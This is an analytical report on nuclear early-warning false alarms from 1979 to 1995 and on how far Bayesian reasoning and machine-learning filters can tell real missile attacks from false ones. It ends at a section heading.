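Hart and Goldwater also found "an air of confusion" at the command posts even after officers had recognised the data as false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that arrived during that confusion. Brown feared that repeated false alarms would teach people to ignore a real warning.

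### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

The Soviet case is harder to check, because no official review is public and most of the story comes from the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, and a few of his colleagues. David Hoffman interviewed Petrov for his history *The Dead Hand* (2009). Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was in charge at a satellite command centre south of Moscow when the computer reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more.

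Soviet satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that the sun, the satellite and some high clouds happened to line up that night, and sunlight reflected from the clouds resembled rocket exhaust in the sensor's data.

Petrov told his superiors within minutes that the alarm was false, although he later said he had thought the odds were about even. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles when it had more than a thousand. He also knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. Ground radars showed nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because missiles from America would have taken time to rise above the radars' horizon. He told the BBC in 2013 that he was sure only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened.

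Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, but they probably overstate his role. He could not launch anything himself. When he received an award in New York in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that a decision to use nuclear weapons would have needed confirmation from several systems. Podvig also doubts that the Soviet Union had a policy of launching on warning, which is another reason to think these accounts overstate Petrov's role.

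Those who think the danger was real stress how tense that autumn was. Earlier in the month a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a secret American review from 1990, which concluded that Washington, without meaning to, might have put its dealings with Moscow on a "hair trigger". The review, which dealt with the wider war scare and not the satellite alarm, is good evidence that Soviet leaders were frightened in 1983, but it does not show what they would have done if Petrov had called the warning real. Their radars would still have shown no incoming missiles before any could have landed.

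### A real rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the island of Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian early-warning radars detected it, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear command system became active, as Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) recounts.

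The rocket had several stages and climbed steeply from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where American submarines might operate. It looked to the radar crews like a Trident missile. Even a single missile was worrying, because Russian planners had long feared that an attack would open with one nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, meant to disable their radars and communications. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

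Bruce Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel wrote in *Scientific American* in 1997 that senior officers took about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was heading out to sea. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase connects the president with his military commanders, and opening it falls far short of ordering a launch, so the episode may have been less dangerous than it sounds. But the warning reached Yeltsin, while both NORAD alarms ended before anyone got the US president on the phone. Russian officers could not rule out the warning by checking their equipment, because the equipment had correctly detected a real rocket.

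### How often did warnings reach senior officers?

These five alarms are a small and dramatic selection from a very large number of warnings. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives yearly counts that NORAD supplied. Hayes reproduces these counts, which follow the stages an American warning passed through.

The lowest stage was the missile display conference, a call linking the main command posts. In most cases, a sensor had picked up something harmless, or staff had moved or reconfigured a sensor and expected odd readings. In a smaller number of conferences, listed separately in the table, duty officers were evaluating a possible threat to North America.

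If NORAD's commander thought a threat might be real, the next stage was a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started the first steps to protect the forces. According to a White House table published by the National Security Archive, if NORAD then had medium or high confidence that an attack was under way, the call would immediately become a missile attack conference, which could include the president. When Marsh wrote, nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

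| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences to evaluate a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years, officers held 999 conferences on possible threats but only six threat assessment conferences, so duty officers evidently dismissed nearly every possible threat at the lowest stage.

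The number of possible threats in the table rose almost sixfold, but Marsh attributes this to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules about when to hold a conference. The threat assessment conferences stopped after 1980, but NORAD had also changed its procedure. Its commander now checked with the sensor sites first, and would probably take no further action if they had detected nothing. Faults may therefore have continued without leading to a threat assessment conference. The National Security Archive cites Blair, a former missile launch officer, who wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 but had not triggered alerts.

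Of the six threat assessment conferences, Hart and Goldwater list the four from 1979 and 1980. One came from the NORAD test data and one from the faulty chip, but the other two began with real objects in the sky. Marsh treats all six as false alarms in which the sensor site had no sign of a launch, which cannot be right for at least those two.

On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon detected an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and the system reported it as a submarine-launched missile. Odom got a call about this false alarm too, at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

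The conference of March 1980 is even more relevant here, because the missiles were real. The Soviet navy had fired four in training from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, where launches were not unusual. But Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one of them might reach an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended after about five minutes, once officers knew where the missiles would come down. As in Norway fifteen years later, the sensors had worked and the uncertainty was about what the missile was for.

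The table is also an imperfect measure of danger because officers called these conferences for different reasons. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes a threat assessment conference as the step that follows when a second sensor system supports the first. But in November 1979 and June 1980, no sensor supported the warnings. Officers held the 3 June conference partly to close the incident, so counting it as a near disaster treats a safety measure as a sign of danger.

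Comparable figures for today aren't public, so outsiders don't know how many missile launches now lead to a conference or how far up the conferences go. Hayes cites six to twenty missiles as typical of an uneventful shift for the satellite crews at Buckley, and notes that the total has reached hundreds in a day in recent wars.

### Safeguards or luck?

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) may contain the largest collection of such episodes. It lists 60 incidents between 1945 and 2015 that might have led to nuclear war. Besides false alarms, these include political crises, accidents with nuclear weapons, attempts by groups to acquire them, and the Second World War, which is the only nuclear war so far.

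Baum and colleagues did not calculate a probability from the list because historians disagree about how close each incident came to war. They give the example of a Soviet submarine that American ships forced to the surface during the Cuban missile crisis. In some accounts, its commander ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused his consent. In others, Arkhipov only helped calm him down, and the submarine never came close to firing. More broadly, Patricia Lewis and colleagues argued in 2014 that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, while Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none had come close since 1945.

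Brown defended the safeguards when he wrote to Carter about the 1979 alarm. He argued that a freak error had put the system under severe strain, and that people had caught it in minutes by comparing independent sources. Hart and Goldwater reached a similar conclusion about 1980. They found that people had corrected the electronic failures and that the country was in no way close to nuclear war. Sending crews to their bombers was a precaution, since bombers can be recalled and many steps remain between starting their engines and attacking.

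The political scientist Scott Sagan disagreed in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), according to the National Security Archive's summary. He saw the alarms as "normal accidents", failures that complicated systems produce from time to time however careful their operators are. In his view, officials blamed a 46-cent chip or a wrong tape to avoid questioning the design of the whole system. He also thought that if the false data had appeared during a crisis or Soviet missile tests, officers might have been more nervous and launched the bombers, or done something worse.

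The documents support Sagan's account of how officials learned. In November 1979 Brown told Carter that a new rule on connecting test computers had made a repeat impossible. The rule may have prevented that exact fault from recurring, but seven months later a different part of the same system produced another false warning of attack. Brown then wrote that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, had already complained in 1979 that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

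Still, the system changed. NORAD had launched fighters in November 1979, but it launched none in June 1980. It got its separate test centre that September, and redesigned the line-checking messages so that they no longer looked like attack reports with the numbers left blank. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's reports with the direct feed from the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft. A Pacific Command history in the National Security Archive's collection records that the Joint Chiefs also placed restrictions on moving forces in response to unconfirmed computer data.

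Sagan's point about coincidence is harder to settle. The Soviet launches that set off the conference in March 1980 came 80 days before the chip failed, so both parts of the coincidence occurred in the same year. If they were unrelated, the chance of both falling in the same half-hour was tiny, and Marsh calculated very long waits for two independent false alarms to overlap. But in a crisis they might be related, because both sides would be moving forces and watching each other do so. After the June alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing to take off and respond in kind, setting off a chain reaction. A Pentagon official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

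There have been too few false alarms for the absence of a nuclear launch to settle the argument, as with the recent attacks on warning radars. A more useful measure is how many checks remained when each alarm ended. Quite a few remained in the American alarms of 1979 and 1980: the satellites and radars had detected nothing, NORAD had not assessed an attack as real, and nobody had asked the president for a decision. The claim that these alarms nearly caused a war is therefore hard to defend. But they all happened in peacetime, and most of the checks worked because there was no missile.

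### Which checks would work on a real missile?

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended because satellites and radars showed no attack. Most of what stopped past alarms would not help if the missile were real and only its warhead were in doubt. If China fired a DF-26 at the American air base on Guam during a war over Taiwan, for example, dual phenomenology (checking a warning with two independent types of sensor) could confirm the launch but not whether the warhead was nuclear. RAND raises the same problem with conventional weapons launched on converted intercontinental missiles.

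The pattern on the screen would not help distinguish a conventional warhead from a nuclear one either. In June 1980 the numbers were too erratic to believe. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* contrasts them with the 1979 test data, which formed a recognisable attack pattern. A conventional missile would also produce a believable pattern, because it would be a real missile.

The alarms of March 1980 and January 1995 ended when tracking showed that the missiles would land somewhere harmless. Tracking would also end an alarm over a Chinese test shot into the ocean. If a missile were heading for Guam, better tracking would make officers surer of the target but would not show whether the warhead was nuclear.

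Petrov's argument that a real attack would involve more than a few missiles would give the president a reason to wait, though it would not identify the warhead. The argument does not help in a case like the Norwegian rocket if officers believe that an attack would begin with one nuclear explosion meant to blind them, because they would then expect to see a single missile.

Political context is the only past check that directly helps officers judge the type of warhead. Khrushchev's presence in New York made an attack less likely in 1960, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the early scepticism in 1979 to low tension. A DF-26 fired early in a conventional war would probably carry a conventional warhead, but officers could be much less sure of that if China were losing.

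Advance notice could also have prevented the 1995 alarm if it had reached the right people, but a state is unlikely to announce a wartime strike to its target. The remaining option is to wait, which is how Petrov finally became certain, but doubt about the warhead type would last until the missile landed.

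## Why can a very accurate detector still be wrong most of the time?

Most of an accurate detector's alarms can be false if what it looks for is rare enough. Even a very low false-alarm rate produces some mistakes when the detector examines many harmless events. If attacks are extremely rare, those mistakes will outnumber the correct alarms. Officers who doubted their screens in 1979 did so partly because they thought a Soviet attack was unlikely that morning. Bayes' theorem gives an exact rule for combining a judgement like theirs with the evidence from a sensor.

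### Bayes' rule in odds form

Analysts call the probability of an attack before an alarm the prior, and the probability after it the posterior. If a system examines many similar events, the natural prior is the base rate, meaning how often an attack occurs among all of them. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

The upright bar stands for "given". The same rule holds with "no attack" in place of "attack", and dividing one equation by the other removes P(alarm). What remains is the same odds formula that applies to warheads:

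posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The odds of an attack are its probability divided by the probability of no attack. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is P(alarm | attack) ÷ P(alarm | no attack).

In an invented peacetime example, one event in a million is an attack, and the system detects 99% of attacks but also raises an alarm for one harmless event in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900. An alarm therefore raises the odds of an attack from about one to a million to about 9,900 to a million, which is a probability of about 1%.

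If 100 out of 100 million events were attacks, 99 of them would set off the alarm. The other 99,999,900 events would set it off about 10,000 times. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be true.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) states that when a system flags suspects in a large population, its flags become less reliable once the expected number of false ones is comparable to the number of true ones, and almost worthless when the false ones far outnumber the true. Requiring stronger evidence before raising a flag cuts false flags very quickly, but past a certain point the system also starts to miss real targets.

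Reducing false alarms helps far more than improving detection. If the system in the example caught every attack instead of 99% of them, only about 1% of its alarms would be true. If it instead raised a tenth as many false alarms, 9% would be true. This is why Standley, Nuño and Sharpe assumed perfect detection and varied only the false-alarm rate in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*.

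The real rates are not public, but the invented ones are not unreasonable. *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* (Grim, 2025) reports that the US Space Force's warning crews tracked tens of thousands of infrared events in two years. If that means about 50,000, a base rate of one in a million would mean one attack every 40 years, and the detector would raise two or three false alarms a year.

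### What a second sensor adds

The case for dual phenomenology is that if two sensors make their mistakes independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. A second sensor as good as the first would bring the combined ratio to about 98 million, and an alarm from both would be true about 99% of the time.

Suppose the second sensor repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because the two share software or the same odd event confuses both. A double false alarm then happens once in 100,000 harmless events instead of once in 100 million. The combined likelihood ratio drops to about 98,000, and an alarm from both sensors is true only about 9% of the time. The second sensor multiplies the odds that the alarm is true by about ten, whereas an independent one would multiply them by 9,900. A double alarm would be more likely true than false only if the second sensor repeated fewer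 than about one in a hundred of the first one's false alarms.

Errors with a shared cause are easy to overlook. In June 1980, screens at two command posts showed missiles because the same faulty chip produced false numbers on both. An officer who treated the screens as independent evidence would have counted the same error twice.

A sensor that detects nothing also provides evidence. If the second sensor catches 99% of attacks, it is about a hundred times as likely to detect nothing when there is no attack as when there is one. In the peacetime example, detecting nothing would cut the probability of an attack from 1% to 0.01%. This holds only if the sensor is running and in a position to detect the attack. If a radar has been destroyed, or the missiles could not yet have come within its range, the lack of a detection is not evidence either way.

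Combining sensors does not help to identify a warhead. If each sensor has a likelihood ratio of 1 on that question, two together still have a ratio of 1.

### A "nuclear" verdict in wartime

A hypothetical program identifies each kind of warhead correctly 90% of the time, which is a generous assumption because the two versions of a missile may differ little from outside. Its "nuclear" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. If one missile in 1,000 is nuclear, that verdict raises the odds from 1:999 to 9:999, so it is correct about 0.9% of the time.

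If 300 missiles arrived a day, the program would wrongly label about 30 conventional ones "nuclear". A nuclear missile would arrive about once every three days, so there would be about 100 false "nuclear" labels for each real one. For a "nuclear" label to be even as likely right as wrong, the program would have to classify 99.9% of conventional missiles and 99.9% of nuclear missiles correctly.

Three hundred missiles a day is realistic for a large war, since Hayes puts recent wars at hundreds a day. On a quiet shift at Buckley, with six to twenty missiles, the program would produce zero to two false verdicts, and the crew could look into each one. On a busy day it would produce more than one an hour. Grim quotes "thousands" of launches over two years. Even the low end of Hayes's range, six per shift with two shifts a day, would come to nearly 9,000 in that time, so the low end is probably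 more typical. A Buckley officer told the BBC's *'Sparring in space'* that recent years had been exceptionally busy.

The invented base rate of one in 1,000 is harder to defend. None of those thousands of launches was a nuclear attack, but that shows only that a very low base rate is reasonable for the wars of the past few years. If there were 3,000 of them and they were a random sample of the launches in some future war, we could be 95% confident that no more than about one in 1,000 launches in that war would be nuclear. But they are nothing like a random sample of the launches in a war between the United States and China.

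### How likely is likely enough?

Whether a 0.9% chance is worth acting on depends on the action. The weighing of costs that can lead cautious leaders to assume the worst also gives a threshold for *p*, the probability that a missile is nuclear. If C_false is the cost of acting when it is conventional, and C_miss is the cost of failing to act when it is nuclear, rearranging the inequality shows that acting is the cheaper choice when:

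*p* > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

This rule is for someone who must choose one or the other, without the option of answering "cannot tell".

If a needless trip to the shelter does a thousandth of the harm of leaving people exposed to a nuclear explosion, a base commander's threshold for sending people to shelters is about 0.1%. A "nuclear" verdict that is true 0.9% of the time is more than enough. For a president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, acting by mistake is the worse error. If starting a nuclear war by mistake is ten times as bad as failing to launch before the warheads land, the threshold is 91%. If it is a thousand times as bad, because submarines could still retaliate later, the threshold is 99.9%, which is higher than even the 99% from two independent sensors in the peacetime example.

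The same threshold can apply to the strength of the evidence instead of the probability. Acting makes sense if the likelihood ratio is greater than (C_false ÷ C_miss) × the prior odds against. In the wartime example, a president who thought a mistaken launch ten times as bad as a missed one would need a likelihood ratio of almost 10,000, while the program's is 9.

Standley and colleagues at the US National Defense University used a test of this kind to examine attack warnings. They measured harm in deaths, using records of wars from 1816 to 2007, and put the chance of an attack on NATO at 8.8% a year. They concluded that no achievable false-alarm rate could justify launching on warning if the retaliation was unlimited in scale. They thought launching on warning might be rational if satellites could confirm that the attack was small, for example ten missiles that could each kill at most a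 million people.

That exception looks too permissive because it uses the probability for a whole year, while an alarm is about the next half-hour. Spread evenly over the year's 17,520 half-hours, 8.8% comes to about one in 200,000. The prior for a nuclear attack should be lower still, since most of the wars in the data were conventional. Using a lower prior strengthens the paper's main conclusion.

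When acting on a false alarm would do little harm, the same reasoning can justify warning of something that will probably not happen. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, applied it to the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. After 26 November, the US Navy intercepted no more radio signals it could attribute to the Japanese carriers. Naval intelligence took the silence to mean that the carriers were in home waters.

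Their model divides the Pacific into triangles and estimates every twelve hours how likely the carriers are to be in each one. From the documents of the time, they judged radio silence four times as likely if the carriers were on the open ocean as if they were near China or the Japanese-held islands to the south. They rated the two American listening stations 70% and 90% reliable, which left a 3% chance that neither was working and the silence meant nothing. If one report depends on another, the model treats the two as a single source.

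In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, an attack on Pearl Harbor was never likely. They started with a 9.5% chance that the carriers' target was Oahu, the island where the base lies, and an 85.5% chance that it was Manila Bay in the Philippines. By 6 December, the estimated chance of an attack on Oahu within a week was still only 2.5%. But they assumed that an alert, which meant sending the fleet to sea and losing some training, would do one hundred-thousandth as much harm as a surprise attack. With these figures, the best time to warn was 2 December, five days before the attack.

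Blum and Paté-Cornell admit that they chose the costs from their own sense of history, but a warning would have been justified even with a much less lopsided ratio. On 5 December, the last day that left the two days they allowed for preparations, the model gave about a 0.5% chance of an attack on Oahu within four days. By the simple threshold, an alert would have been worth issuing even at 500 times the assumed cost. A fleet can return to port after a false alarm, so sending ships to sea is justified at a probability far too low to justify launching a missile.

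### What a crisis changes

In a crisis, people have good reason to think an attack is more likely, so the same signal can lead to a different conclusion. If the prior in the peacetime example rises from one in a million to one in 1,000, one alarm from one sensor means a 91% chance of attack, up from 1%. In the wartime example, if the share of nuclear missiles rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten because one side is losing badly, a "nuclear" verdict is correct half the time. A commander with a threshold of 10% would treat a missile with that verdict as conventional in the first week of the war and as nuclear in the last week, even though the measurements were identical.

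This reasoning is correct if the new prior is right, but it also means that a government that overestimates the danger will find confirmation in signals it would otherwise have dismissed. Outside information can also lower the prior. The crews at Buckley knew in advance about Iran's missile attack on the al-Udeid base in Qatar in June 2025, though the BBC's reporters were told that such advance knowledge was unusual.

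The evidence may also get weaker in a crisis. More missiles and aircraft are moving, operators may lower their standards for reporting, and tired crews make mistakes. If the false-alarm rate in the crisis example rose tenfold, the probability after an alarm would drop from 91% to 50%. An analyst who updates the prior for the crisis but keeps the peacetime likelihood ratio will be too confident.

NORAD seems to have built the prior into its procedures. Bruce Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, wrote in 1993 that NORAD had in effect given "equal weight to infrared satellite sensors, ground radar sensors, and strategic intelligence". Positive signs from any two of the three were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. When intelligence already pointed to an attack, a false alarm from one sensor could therefore produce high confidence, and dual phenomenology no longer protected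 against that error.

That rule makes sense only if intelligence is as good as a radar at telling an attack from its absence. The record is discouraging, since American forces went on alert in 1960, 1962 and 1973 and no attack came. Blair also reported that NORAD thought it justified, in a nuclear crisis, to count an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. Together, the two rules could have produced a high-confidence warning when no sensor had detected anything. They date from the Cold War and may have changed. But in a conventional war, enemies attack radars for ordinary military reasons, as Ukraine and Iran have done, so the loss of a radar is much weaker evidence of a nuclear attack than a peacetime planner might assume.

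Barrett and colleagues tried to work out how much a crisis adds to the danger. Their method was a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how a disaster could come about. At the top is a nuclear launch by the United States or Russia in response to a false alarm. Below it are the events that could lead there. Where several conditions must all hold, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, and where any one of several routes would do, the analyst adds their rates:

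yearly rate of mistaken launch = sum over all routes of (rate of false alarms × probability of each further failure)

They based the alarm rates on NORAD counts from 1977 to 1983 that Marsh had collected. They put the chance of a US–Russian crisis at 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2%, and its length at 13 to 30 days. They assumed that both countries wait for two kinds of sensor to agree in calm times but might act on one unresolved alarm in a crisis.

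Much then depends on whether officers can resolve an alarm in time. In the model, Russian leaders facing land-based missiles in a crisis most likely have 16 minutes. If the check takes 3.5 minutes on average, only about 1% of checks take too long. If the alarm suggests missiles from a submarine near the Russian coast, leaders have almost no time, and nearly every check takes too long.

The mean estimated chance of such a war was 2% a year, the median was 0.9%, and the 90% range was 0.02% to 7%. With these inputs, the two countries would be in crisis for an average of about half a day a year, and that time would account for roughly half of the risk.

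A range from one war in 5,000 years to one in 14 is too wide to be much use as a forecast. The most doubtful inputs are about what leaders would do. Nobody has any record of a leader deciding whether to launch on a false alarm in a crisis, so Barrett and colleagues treated every probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, which averages out at 50%. For calm periods they had one case, Yeltsin's decision not to launch over the Norwegian rocket in 1995, which lowers the average only to one in three. These averages probably overstate the risk from any single alarm, as Barrett and colleagues partly acknowledge, but the model also leaves out many ways for things to go wrong. Its tree has branches for false alarms and nuclear terrorism, but none for the main concern here, a real conventional missile that someone takes for a nuclear one.

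### What survives if the priors are guesses?

All of these calculations start from a prior probability of attack that nobody can measure. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck raised this problem in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* (1995), which applied Bayes' rule to the American nuclear command system. They wrote that the probabilities may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence about nuclear attacks. An analyst must deal with uncertainty about both whether an attack is under way and the probabilities themselves.

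The second kind of doubt affects the probability to use when making a decision about a single alarm. Suppose analysts think the prior is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in ten million. The correct prior is the average of the two, about one in 200,000, which gives a nearly 5% chance that an alarm is true. Using one in a million, the midpoint on a scale of multiples, would give only 1%. The average is higher than this midpoint because the larger prior contributes almost all of it. Barrett and colleagues' mean is more than twice their median for the same reason.

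The lack of evidence is also part of why Baum and colleagues did not estimate the probability of nuclear war, which they thought would take "considerable guesswork". A RAND study of inadvertent nuclear war found that the United States did not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk.

Some conclusions depend on the guesses much less than others. The table uses the same invented sensors as the peacetime example and changes only the prior.

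| Prior probability of attack | One alarm | Two alarms, independent errors | Two alarms, one false alarm in ten shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 99.9% | 49% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 99% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 91% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 49% | 0.1% |

A single alarm is probably false across the whole range, even with a prior 100 times higher than the original guess, and the odds approach even only at the top. The 99% figure for two independent sensors is less secure, because it falls to about 50% if attacks are 100 times rarer than supposed. In every row, if the sensors share one false alarm in ten, the probability of a real attack falls as much as it would if attacks were about 1,000 times rarer. Engineers can look for shared faults, but nobody can observe the true rate of nuclear attack.

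Comparisons between policies can also be valid even if the total risk estimates are wrong. In the fault-tree model, if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. This change would help even if the 0.9% figure were wrong by a factor of ten, because it would give officers more time to check an alarm. How much it would help, though, depends on the assumed decision times.

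Years without an inadvertent nuclear war can rule out high estimates of the yearly risk, but slowly. Barrett and colleagues calculated that the 37 such years from 1975 to 2012 were enough to reject a yearly risk above 8% with 95% confidence. The years since then lower that limit to about 6%, still three times their mean estimate.

A calculation cannot reveal that its own prior is wrong. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model of Pearl Harbor needed about 14,000 probability judgements, most of which a computer filled in by rule, and they warn that an analyst will never learn from the model that those judgements are mistaken. The model started with Manila Bay nine times as likely a target as Oahu, and ten days of radio silence fell far short of reversing that order.

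For the warhead question, the prior matters less than whether the program can tell nuclear and conventional warheads apart at all. With the likelihood ratio of 9 from the wartime example, a "nuclear" verdict is more likely to be false than true if fewer than one missile in ten is nuclear. The share in China's regional forces could be higher, since up to about a third of their launchers might have a nuclear warhead available for a first salvo. If one missile in three were nuclear, the verdict would be true 82% of the time. But if the two versions of the missile differ so little that the program is right only 55% of the time about each, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, and the same verdict raises the probability of a nuclear warhead from 33% to only 38%.

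## What can machine learning add, and where does it fail?

Engineers can get the likelihood ratios a warning system needs by calculating from physics how a missile or a sunlit cloud should look to a sensor, or by using machine learning to estimate the difference from past examples. Machine learning works well when there are many examples and future cases resemble them, which is roughly true of missile launches but not of nuclear attacks.

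### What is in use in 2026

The best-documented American project is a filter for false tracks, the spurious missile paths that appear in infrared satellite data. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, writes that Space Force crews follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These two figures probably count different things, because together they would imply about five real events a month, and crews at Buckley often see more missiles than that in one shift. The 1,200 may refer to raw tracks, before existing software removes most of them.

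Northrop Grumman developed the filter, according to Reim in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*. The filter compares dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, with those of past tracks. In a study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it could have removed 80% of the false ones without discarding any real event. The Space Force planned to start using the filter in early 2025 but does not seem to have announced that it did. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, still wrote that November that the filter's benefits would follow "if successful".

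A larger system is in service. Space Operations Command announced that a squadron at Buckley accepted new data-processing software on 23 September 2025. The software is part of FORGE, which is replacing the ground system for the infrared satellites. The announcement does not mention AI. According to Sodders in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, FORGE should support the squadron responsible for round-the-clock national warning by early 2027.

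Other American plans are at an earlier stage. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology, asked companies for a program to combine radar, satellite and intelligence data on space and missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* calls for results within five seconds, and preferably two. The request is not specifically about nuclear warning. ExecutiveGov's list of the Space Force's categories of AI includes tools that help missile-warning operators identify tracked threats, but it does not make clear whether crews already use them.

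Most of the public evidence on China is research papers. The Star's *China deploys prototype of missile defence system with planet-wide coverage* (2025) reports that engineers at a radar institute in Nanjing built a data platform for early warning, and that the armed forces have deployed a prototype. The platform combines radar, satellite, optical and electronic data, and can schedule up to 1,000 data-processing tasks at once. Some reports mistakenly said 1,000 missiles instead of 1,000 tasks. Asia Times traced the claim to a paper in *Modern Radar* and described the system as a proposal. A working prototype seems plausible, but nobody outside China has confirmed how the armed forces use it or how much of it relies on machine learning.

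Even less is public about Russia. Its best-known automated system is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership. It predates modern machine learning, and its designers kept a human crew involved.

| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| In service | FORGE data processing, with no announced AI role | Prototype data platform, according to its developers | Little public information on AI |
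| Funded or sought | False-track filter; DIU's program for combining threat data | Little public information | Little public information |
| Research | Tests of the filter on past tracks | Programs that combine many sensors to recognise missiles | Little public information |
| Official position | Humans decide on nuclear use | Same, agreed with the United States in 2024 | Not a party to that agreement |

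Experts disagree about how fast AI is entering nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, with exceptions such as protecting nuclear communications from hackers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls AI's potential role in nuclear operations "an emerging reality". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the second includes intelligence analysis, targeting and other work that surrounds nuclear command. The Pentagon already uses AI for some of that work in conventional war.

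The 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not limit the software used to inform a president about a possible attack. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, argues in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) that the worst risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up decisions.

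### The case for using it

The main argument for machine learning is that people cannot keep up with the data. The United States is adding dozens of warning satellites, and Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller of the FORGE programme told Sodders that the old ground system could not process everything they will send. Anita McCorvey, whose team proposed the false-track filter, wants to reduce what operators must read and evaluate until "all they have to do is make the final decision".

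An 80% cut in false tracks would help crews considerably. If the filter also keeps every real track, the odds that a remaining track is real rise fivefold. For example, 1,200 false tracks for each real one would fall to 240. Crews would still need to examine the remaining tracks, almost all of them false, but they could spend about five times as long on each.

Agahi adds that a program could compare a new launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect sensor readings that suggest a malfunction. If officers could identify the missile type sooner, they would know its likely range and whether a conventional version exists. Several Chinese analysts cited by Richter and Tom expect AI to improve the quality of warning data, help tell real alarms from false ones and leave more time for decisions.

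How much time machine learning could save depends on how much of the delay comes from computing. Reports about China's satellites suggest that they detect a missile 90 seconds after launch and that the alert reaches a command centre after three or four minutes. Instant processing would therefore save at most two and a half minutes. For a submarine-launched missile with a 15-minute flight, the time left for confirmation, conference and decision would increase from four or five minutes to six and a half. That would matter a great deal to a president, but faster processing would not bring the missile above a radar's horizon any sooner or determine what is in the warhead.

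Past false alarms show some of the same limits. A program trained to spot faulty equipment would probably have caught the erratic numbers from NORAD's failing chip in 1980, but so would a much simpler check on the messages. The 1979 test data would have been harder to catch because its designers had made it look like a real attack. A filter might have recognised the sunlit clouds of 1983 if the satellite had recorded similar glare before, but the system was new.

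### Nothing nuclear to learn from

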